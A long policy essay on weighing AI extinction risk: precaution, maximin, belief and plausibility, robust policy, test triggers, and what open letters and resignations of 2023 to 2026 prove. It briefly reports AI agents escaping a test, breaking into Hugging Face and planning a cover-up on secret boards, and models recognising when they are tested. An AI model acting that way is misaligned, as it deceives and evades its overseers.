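Carpenter and colleagues think the main difficulty with advanced AI is listing the possible harms, because many of them haven't occurred to anyone. They propose that some teams write detailed stories of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium across Atlanta. The underwriters' probabilities for AI might be no better than the forecasters',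 but detailed stories would at least reveal harms missing from the list. The teams would also need to write about restrictions that backfire.

### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions and sorts the main ones by strength.

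The weak version comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A legislator who accepts this can't reject the licence just because scientists disagree about AI, but she can still reject it as too expensive or useless.

The strong version, from a 1998 conference at the Wingspread center in Wisconsin, doesn't mention costs and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, as the licence would do for developers. A still stronger version forbids the activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur". No developer could meet that standard, and neither could the licence, because nobody can show that it won't backfire.

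Industry groups have promoted a rival innovation principle. Under its strongest form, new technology should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, since both require regulators to count the losses from blocking something safe as well as those from allowing something harmful. In the first table, those losses are 10 and 80.

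In Kaivanto's model, regulators compare the expected losses from wrongly allowing a technology and from wrongly blocking it. They block it if wrongly allowing it would be far worse, allow it if wrongly blocking it would be far worse, and otherwise wait and monitor. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence can help distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. When it can't, the rule reduces to the same 1-in-9 break-even point, so Kaivanto's version of precaution also needs a probability. He recommends sandboxes, which are limited trials under a regulator's supervision, for specific uses of AI, but not for the general-purpose models that worry people most.

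Another defense of precaution assumes that most surprises are unpleasant. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes Grant and Quiggin, who consider a regulator choosing between an option with well-understood consequences and one that depends on unknown unknowns. Under that assumption, a regulator who analyzes only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the second option. Releasing an AI system unlike any before it fits the second option fairly well. But someone has to show that most surprises from AI would be unpleasant, and a long delay could also bring surprises.

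### Maximin and the licence

Tokson applies maximin directly to AI and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving the industry alone or waiting to see what happens. He called California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models.

He limits the rule to a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe, and the rule needs that limit. Phillips-Robins describes a drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Maximin without a limit would keep the drug off the market. But deciding which risks are nontrivial requires a judgment about probability, and Phillips-Robins thinks anyone who has the numbers to set the limit might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis.

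In practice, maximin gives no reason to prefer the licence, because extinction would remain possible and would be the worst case whether or not the licence passed. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics, which no policy can rule out. The problem doesn't arise in the first table only because restriction is assumed to work well enough to cap the loss at 20.

Sunstein's reservations are about what precaution gives up. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited situations with three features: no reliable probabilities, little to gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and alternatives with outcomes that people could hardly accept. AI lacks the second feature because eliminating its worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and wealth. A society that spent heavily to prevent each of a thousand catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing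 left for a terrible but less severe disaster that was 90% likely.

Sunstein does reject the common complaint that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, because the complaint assumes the chooser knows the odds. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their potential gains are similar and caution doesn't require giving up too much. A requirement to report safety incidents easily meets these conditions, while a permanent ban on advanced AI probably doesn't. The licence falls between the two, depending on how long it delays useful systems. Sunstein still considers strong protection reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

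Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies start with cost-benefit analysis and then make a separate qualitative argument. He distrusts the numbers alone because extreme outcomes can dominate them. Climate scientists, for instance, give about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. Depending on the shape of the probability curve, the chance of warming above ten degrees could be practically zero or more than 1%. For the licence, the agency would have to explain in its qualitative argument how an examiner could recognize a dangerous model and what would happen next.

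### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks what the chances are of rolling a star.

Suppose you can see three of six sides, and one has a star and two are blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of a star is 1/3. Your Belief, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6, because you have seen a star on only one of the six sides. Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against a star, so the two blank sides reduce it to 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

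Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out. Two experts can then give the same probability of 0.25 for very different reasons:

| Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
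|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The first expert thinks she has all the relevant information, while the second bases his 25% on less than half a percent of it. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

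The answers could change what the legislator does. If she trusts the first expert, she has little to gain from further research, and 25% is well above the 1-in-9 break-even. The second expert's answer is compatible with almost any probability, so she can't use it to determine which side of the break-even she is on. She would then have more reason to pay for tests and to prefer a law that she can tighten or repeal later. The questions may also help her see what experts disagree about. Lohn shows that a skeptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it.

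But the method doesn't set a level of Belief or Plausibility that justifies a law. Lohn expects that high Plausibility may lead to more aggressive policies. Plausibility can also be high simply because nobody has studied the question, and then the number adds little to the lawyer's "you cannot rule it out." An opponent of the licence could cite the same expert's low Belief.

Combining experts' judgments is also a problem. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is instead evidence against catastrophe, one standard formula gives a Belief of about 4% and a Plausibility of 4%, while another gives 3% and 32%. The formulas differ in whether they count disagreement between the experts as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming,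 and that experts would still be putting numbers on something they may not know.

### Policies for people who disagree

Policymakers can also look for policies that work reasonably well whoever turns out to be right. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. Analysts who use his approach start with a plan and ask what distinguishes the futures in which it succeeds "from those in which it fails" (RAND, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*). They then look for changes that would help it succeed in more of them. One such change to the licence might be to cover systems that companies use only internally.

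Robust policies can be ambitious. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) collects 100 climate-economy models from the published literature and ranks policies by their largest regret in any of the models. As its title indicates, guarding against model errors favors faster emissions cuts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) applies the idea to AI. It argues that the two camps can't simply compromise, because a measure that helps in one future can do damage in the other. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same systems. Releasing models openly would spread power and reduce that dependence, but it might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

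"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing now to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Three of its four groups of policies are meant to help however AI develops. One protects democratic foundations such as a free press, another builds expertise in government and pays for research on risk, and a third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group, which includes open releases of AI models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

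Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies, but they could still leave large regret in Savage's sense, because a policy that never does harm can be far too weak. Suppose resilience alone costs 3 if AI is benign and 50 if it is dangerous. With the costs in the first table, it has the lowest expected cost when the chance of danger is between about 6% and 19%. But if AI is dangerous, resilience costs 30 more than restriction would have. At a 50% chance of danger, its expected cost is 26.5, compared with 15 for restriction.

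Resilience also depends on having a chance to recover. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society dealt with computer worms through better software and rewards for finding flaws, without restricting access to computers. Those improvements came partly in response to damaging attacks, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Resilience measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA that a terrorist might use, could still block some routes to extinction.

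Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary restrictions. They reply that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time and governments would have to keep tightening them. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, even where both camps agree. The legislator should therefore compare the licence with the resilience measures that Congress is likely to fund, not with an ideal program. She could also vote for both, since a licence doesn't rule out incident reporting.

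### Acting when the evidence changes

A government can also decide in advance what evidence would make it act. Carpenter and colleagues discuss Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut down a model that showed a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A law could work the same way, with the licence requirement taking effect only after a specified test result or incident.

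*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes California politicians who opposed SB 1047 because there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. A useful trigger, such as a failed safety test, has to come before any casualties.

Suppose the legislator puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 5%, and a test catches 30% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. After a failed test, the chance of danger rises to about 14%, which is above the 1-in-9 break-even, so the licence requirement should take effect. After a pass, the chance falls only to about 4%. The test would miss seven out of ten dangerous models, and it could miss more if some behaved well only during testing. If the true risk is high, a law that requires a licence only after a failed test will usually take effect too late.

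Even a good trigger is useless if nobody is ready to respond. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal research institute LawAI argues that governments should build the capacity to oversee AI while they are still uncertain about its benefits and dangers. That would mean hiring examiners and giving them legal powers before any alarming result appears. This would cost money even if no such result ever appeared, but much less than a licensing requirement that delayed every release.

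A dormant licence might also attract votes from both sides. A skeptic who expects models to keep passing the tests would think the requirement unlikely to take effect, while a worried legislator would not have to pass a new law in an emergency. They would still have to agree on the tests beforehand, including how many dangerous models the tests could miss.

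## What open letters, warnings and resignations show

The campaigner told the legislator that hundreds of experts are asking for action. That may be true, but the legislator still has to work out what she can conclude from it. A hundred people may have signed an open letter because each saw something alarming, or because they all read the same essay.

### The calls of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading laboratory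 announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter, also signed this statement, which committed them to no specific action.

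In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. None of the four texts gave a probability of catastrophe.

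### September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on X on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave a time frame for this possibility but no probability. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

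The percentage in the headlines came from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that his warning covered the next ten years and that he said the company was "trying its best". Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes the figure as Hubinger's personal estimate of the odds of extinction and reports him saying that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

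Other people soon changed the figure. By November, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) was attributing an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction to "AI executives", although the original estimate was "more than 10%" and came from one researcher. Shendruk's version, which moved the deadline to 2030, may have combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's "end of the decade".

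On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive joined in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed publicly, and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Amodei's most specific fear was that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

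His call named policies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a series of possible agreements with rival governments, in order of difficulty: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, then a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national law with the power to block unsafe models, which is close to the licence.

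Politicians reacted to Coxon within about two days. Lichtenberg quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, calling the risk "scary as hell". Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and that month's White House accord did not require one.

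### Two letters from mathematicians

The mathematicians wrote two easily confused letters that month. Tao (2026) posted the earlier one, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on September 11 on behalf of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Three days before, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists used "misalignment" to mean that the companies' goals differ from those of mathematicians, whereas in AI safety it usually means that a system's goals differ from those its makers intended. The medallists argued that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

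The medallists' declaration had more than 7,000 signatures by September 18, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The declaration proposes no law and doesn't mention extinction, so it would be wrong to count its signatories among people alarmed about extinction. In one of the two responses, the Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen objects that what counts as mathematical understanding has always evolved.

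She would be equally wrong to count the refusals as reassurance. The reasons Gowers (2026) gives in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* don't bear on whether AI might kill everyone. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he mainly objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He thinks some mathematicians care most about solving problems and others about understanding, that it has been good to have both, and that nobody should tell half of them their temperament is wrong. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to its models but has never paid him.

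Jacob Tsimerman didn't sign either, though he was probably more worried about extinction than most of those who did. He had announced immediately after receiving his own Fields Medal that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone.

Forty-two mathematicians who belong to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, sent its president the letter about danger to humanity on September 16. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and wanted the society to declare an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. On October 29 the society held a conference on mathematics and AI, with about 300 people attending in person and 700 online. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference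 in mind.

### How much a hundred signatures can prove

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a signature should change our confidence in a claim. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99. A piece of evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

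Take the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe unless governments act, and suppose the legislator starts at 1%. Suppose also that a typical expert would sign a warning 55% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and *k* independent signatures give

new odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.1^*k*

Experts' signatures are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing that one expert signed doesn't help us predict whether another will. If all 100 signatories rely on the same argument, their signatures count as only one piece of evidence.

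| Independent judgments behind 100 signatures | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 117 | 54% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 99% |

The letter looks the same in every row. A legislator who assumed that all the signatures were independent, when they really reflected ten separate judgments, would be almost certain of a catastrophe that she should consider unlikely. The effect on her vote depends on her initial estimate. Ten independent signatures would raise the forecaster's 5% to 12%, just past the 1-in-9 break-even point between restricting AI and proceeding in the earlier example. A hundred signatures that relied on one argument would raise it only to 5.5%.

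The warnings of September 2026 were far from independent. Coxon, Hubinger and the two colleagues who backed Coxon's account, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, had all worked at the company Amodei runs. They may have disagreed about much, but they had seen many of the same models and heard many of the same arguments.

The mathematicians have a better claim to independence. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that they "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying. He is right about the speed. The signatories had watched leading models go in three months from the level of a strong student to solving open research problems, and a mathematician can judge a proof without trusting the company that produced it. But a proof doesn't show whether people will keep control of the system that wrote it. The mathematicians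 probably relied on much the same arguments as everyone else to conclude that rapid progress could lead to extinction.

People may also sign because others have. In an information cascade, later observers see so many endorsements that they stop using their own judgment and copy the group. If the first two signatories made up their own minds and the other 98 copied them, the legislator's 1% should rise to 1.2%.

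The size of Coxon's audience is no better as evidence. His post had more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon didn't have a hundred times as much evidence as Sharma. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to disbelieve him either.

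### The people who did not sign

If a signature is evidence of danger, a considered refusal is evidence against it. In the example, an expert would refuse 45% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false, so each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.9. Suppose the organizers approached 200 experts and half of them signed. Together, the 100 signatures and 100 refusals multiply the odds by 0.37, lowering the legislator's estimate from 1% to 0.37%. Her estimate falls because she should have expected 110 signatures if the danger were real.

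She therefore needs to know how many experts the organizers approached, a number open letters seldom include. Even with that number, she can't treat every missing name as a refusal. Some people never saw the letter, and others objected to a different part of it, as Gowers did with the medallists' declaration. Terence Tao supported the Royal Society letter but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry.

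A public resignation from a large company can be weak evidence of danger. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of quitting with a public warning even if there is no unusual danger. The chance that at least one of them does so is 95%. If real danger doubled each employee's chance, it would be 99.8%. Hearing that somebody resigned would therefore barely help a legislator distinguish the two cases. A legislator would learn much more from the share of employees who have left in protest.

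### What a warning costs

A warning is also weak evidence if the speaker would have issued it anyway. If an executive gains from talking about danger whether or not it exists, his warning is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the legislator should ignore it. Critics said something like this about Amodei's essay, as part of a larger argument over motives. Less controversially, an executive who calls for every company to slow down gives up little until his own company does so. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. Amodei did make one promise that didn't depend on his rivals, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

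Coxon gave up more. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he lost his stake in the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but strict regulation might well reduce their value, so it is hard to explain his warning as an attempt to get rich. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't make him a better judge of extinction risk than a colleague who believes the opposite and stayed.

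A change of mind can also be informative, because it suggests that the person has met a new fact or argument. Hinton once thought general AI was decades away and later shortened his estimate. Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before he signed the medallists' declaration. But according to Howlett, Tao's stated complaint is that companies are racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". Someone could share that complaint while thinking extinction very unlikely.

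Few people have both independence from AI companies and inside knowledge of them. The Royal Society letter, *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, states that none of its signatories has "any significant involvement with AI companies". That protects them from the suspicion that Amodei faces, but they know less than his staff about models that nobody outside the company has used.

For this reason, the facts in an insider's warning may be its most useful part. Hubinger's 10% estimate has the same weaknesses as other extinction forecasts. His statement that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems is more reliable, because he leads the team that would need one and the admission is awkward for his employer. A congressional committee could call him to testify and ask for the relevant documents.

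Coxon offered another such fact when he told Axios that models "know when they're being tested" and think about it. If he is right, that is a reason to worry about the models, but also to doubt the licence, because an examiner would rely on tests that the models can recognise. The legislator can't use his testimony to support regulation in general and ignore what it implies about the licence.

### A reason to investigate, and a demand from voters

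A call for action can be useful without changing the legislator's estimate much. Gowers had always been more anxious about climate change than about extinction from AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. Tsimerman was founding an AI safety institute and invited Gowers to advise it. Gowers accepted and began to read. He took the experts' worry as a sign that his own opinion might be badly informed, though he did not adopt their estimate.

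The legislator could respond in the same way by holding an inquiry. A $10 million inquiry would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 480 million, compared with 1 in 48,000 for the licence, so a letter much too weak to justify the licence might still justify the inquiry. The inquiry would need the power to make companies answer, because it cannot lower the risk if its findings cannot affect any decision.

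A call for action is also political pressure, and elected representatives are supposed to pay attention to what people want, whether or not the signatories are right. But if a legislator treats a letter as pressure, a Fields medallist's signature counts the same as any other citizen's, and a good opinion poll is a better guide to what people want than a list of those who chose to sign.

She would also need to find out what the public is angry about. Lichtenberg writes that Coxon's warning came when many Americans had already turned against data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents disagreed that building them rapidly is a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. A licence for large models might do nothing about electricity bills. Lichtenberg also describes the post's 100 million views as 100 million accounts signalling that the public is ready to discuss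 extinction. But a view only means that the post appeared on a screen, and the person who saw it may have thought it was nonsense.

### Whether to defer to the worried experts

A legislator can't check whether an unreleased model is deceiving its examiners. If she refuses to defer to people who can, she must rely on her own guess or on the guesses of critics who know no more than she does. She already defers to engineers about bridges and to doctors about vaccines. In Todd's review of forecasts, AI experts judged the speed of progress better than superforecasters did, so she has some reason to listen when they say AI is progressing faster than they can handle.

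Unlike bridge engineers, though, AI experts have no past cases of extinction to learn from, and they disagree widely. A legislator who defers only to the worried experts is choosing them for their conclusion, and her opponent could collect a hundred signatures from experts who aren't worried. Saying that experts are worried also wouldn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation.

Even modest deference can change her estimate a lot. If she starts at 1% and gives Hubinger's 10% a weight of one-fifth, she arrives at 2.8%. If she also gives one-fifth to a skeptic who says 0.01% and keeps three-fifths for her own view, she still arrives at 2.6%, because a very low estimate can pull an average down only a little. Consulting a skeptic too doesn't cancel the effect of Hubinger's figure, so she has to decide whether that figure deserves any weight.

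Deferring to experts makes more sense on some questions than on others. Mathematicians are the best judges of whether a model can do research mathematics, and safety researchers know how well their own methods work. Neither group has shown that it can estimate the probability of extinction, and neither has special knowledge of how foreign rivals would respond to an American licence. Coxon and Hubinger both took the danger very seriously, but this did not settle even their own response to it, since one left Anthropic and the other stayed.

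### A call with no estimate and no policy

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 gives no probability and proposes no policy. A supporter of the licence could quote it, and so could someone who wanted to spend the money on safety research instead. The executives who signed it might support either policy, or neither. The statement can't justify the licence by itself, because it doesn't show how much the licence would reduce the risk. It can lend some support to a policy that someone else has shown to be effective.

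In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it, and is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If so, even a letter in which every expert agreed on a 10% risk would not tell the legislator which laws they had assumed, and the forecaster's 5% has the same problem.

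Naming a policy gives legislators only part of what they need. The 2023 pause letter called for a six-month pause without showing how much safer the world would be at the end of it. Tsimerman comes closer by comparing two measures, one of which he has a reason to favor. According to Gowers, he readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than the mathematical research he left his field to pursue.

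The campaigner could get more such judgments from the people already on her list. Before they see one another's answers, she could ask each of them how much this particular licence would lower the risk and what evidence would change their mind. Some would probably withdraw their support after reading the bill. The others' answers and reasons would be more useful to the legislator than the original hundred names.

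## The charge that talk of catastrophe is used to discredit opponents

Suppose a critic tells the legislator that nobody can defend the forecaster's 5% and that the licence wouldn't help much. The campaigner could answer with evidence on both points. Or she could say that the critic thinks AI is perfectly safe, that even a 1% chance would be enough, or that he is gambling with everyone's lives. Critics charge that people worried about AI often give these last three replies, so that anyone who disagrees looks foolish or reckless and the argument goes unanswered. But each of the three can be fair, depending on what the critic said and what the policy needs.

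### Doubting the number and denying the danger

A person can call a 5% risk estimate a guess without claiming that the risk is zero. The headline of Futrelle's (2026) article, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, blurs this difference, because "deniers" suggests people who reject an established fact. Most of the article's evidence comes from incidents in the summer of 2026. In the worst of them, some 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and planned a cover-up on secret message boards. The incident is good evidence against the claim that AI agents can't slip out of control, but a person could accept every detail of it and still think Hubinger's 10% is a guess.

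*Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay by someone who worries about extinction, gives a clearer example. It criticizes people who want AI developed as fast as possible for dismissing p(doom) as a made-up number, and calls this response "motivated innumeracy". That label covers both a reasonable criticism and a fallacy. Calling the number made up is a reasonable criticism, which Narayanan and Kapoor share, but dismissing the danger for that reason is the safe uncertainty fallacy.

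In the comments beneath the essay, one critic of p(doom) estimates got an answer and another got a put-down. The first argued that if these estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, almost any p(doom) could mean anything from nothing to certainty. A reply pointed out that a tenfold error around 10% gives a range of about 1% to 50%, if the error is in the odds. That corrects the mistake, though the critic could still fairly complain that the range is wide. The second critic called p(doom) useless for policy decisions and asked for measurable criteria. Someone answered, "I don't think you understand how probability works," and linked to an essay on subjective probabilities without saying what the critic had got wrong.

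Some opponents do say there is nothing to worry about. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the idea of an existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact". According to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), President Trump has called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". A supporter of the licence can fairly ask such people to defend a probability close to zero. The CSIS essay defends its view by arguing that earlier panics proved wrong. It recalls a pundit who warned in 2019 of a pandemic that would kill tens of millions, and says that Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone, so the pundit wasn't far off.

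The campaigner can find out which kind of critic she is facing by asking whether he thinks the risk is too low for the policy to be worthwhile. If he says yes, he should give her an argument, but he isn't a denier if he says he doesn't know. The science writer Ball (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that Sanders told the BBC you'd have to be a "moron" not to listen to the experts. Sanders said this without asking what critics think of the risk, though people can listen to the experts and still disagree with them.

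### Retreating to 1%

A speaker might tell an audience that the risk is 20%, meet a critic who shows that the figure comes from a poor survey, and reply that even 1% would be enough to justify action. The critic now seems to be quibbling, and the speaker repeats the 20% figure to the next audience. Nobody seems to have documented a prominent person doing this from start to finish.

The closest case appears in The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*. The journalist Kara Swisher challenged Tristan Harris, who campaigns against the harms of social media and AI, over a claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. The claim came from about 150 answers to one survey question. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later, The Daily Beast reports, he co-wrote a New York Times op-ed that relied on that survey. Harris seems to have backed away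 from the figure and then returned to it, but he didn't say that a smaller one would be enough. Chappell's argument about 1% doesn't fit the charge either, because he starts from the low figure.

A supporter can fairly fall back on a 1% risk estimate if the policy is still worthwhile at 1%. The $100 billion licence breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 48,000. It would have to remove 1/9,600 of the risk if the risk is 20%, or 1/480 if it is 1%. A supporter who expects it to remove a tenth of the risk can give up the higher estimate without weakening her case, and the critic should move on to whether the licence would work.

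On the most optimistic medical forecast, by contrast, a one-year halt to AI development is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is 20%, the halt would have to remove a twenty-fifth of it, but if the risk is 1%, it would have to remove four-fifths. A campaigner who argues for the halt using a 20% estimate and then retreats to 1% has lost most of her case, so the critic was right to question her estimate.

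A speaker can also use the same number for a different event. In a hypothetical example from a comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Alice's p(doom) is 90% because she expects humanity to lose control of its future. Bob expects that too, but he thinks "doom" means everyone dies, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. If Alice defended her 90% with evidence about loss of control and then told the legislator that everyone's children would probably die, she would be using the figure for a claim she hadn't defended. Speakers could prevent both kinds of switch by writing down, before the debate, the event they mean and the lowest probability at which they would still support the policy.

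### Gambling with everyone's lives

Coxon made this phrase famous in a post about OpenAI and Anthropic, which Ball quotes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. *Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends similar wording for general audiences, who may find probabilities off-putting: "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." Here "we" means everyone. Neither statement accuses the critics of a particular law, and it is hard to find a clear example of a well-known campaigner who does. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, found a milder accusation from six speakers, who argued that complacency and denial are delaying AI safety.

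The phrase is fair when applied to a company that believes its product might kill everyone and keeps building it. It would also be fair when applied to a legislator who accepted the 5% estimate and opposed every precaution without giving a reason.

Accusing opponents of gambling with lives is unfair when they dispute the remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to raise existential risk, so on their view people who vote for the licence are gambling with lives. The campaigner would have to show that they are wrong about the licence's effects. Repeating how many lives are at stake doesn't help her, because the same lives are at stake if the licence backfires.

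### The labels critics use

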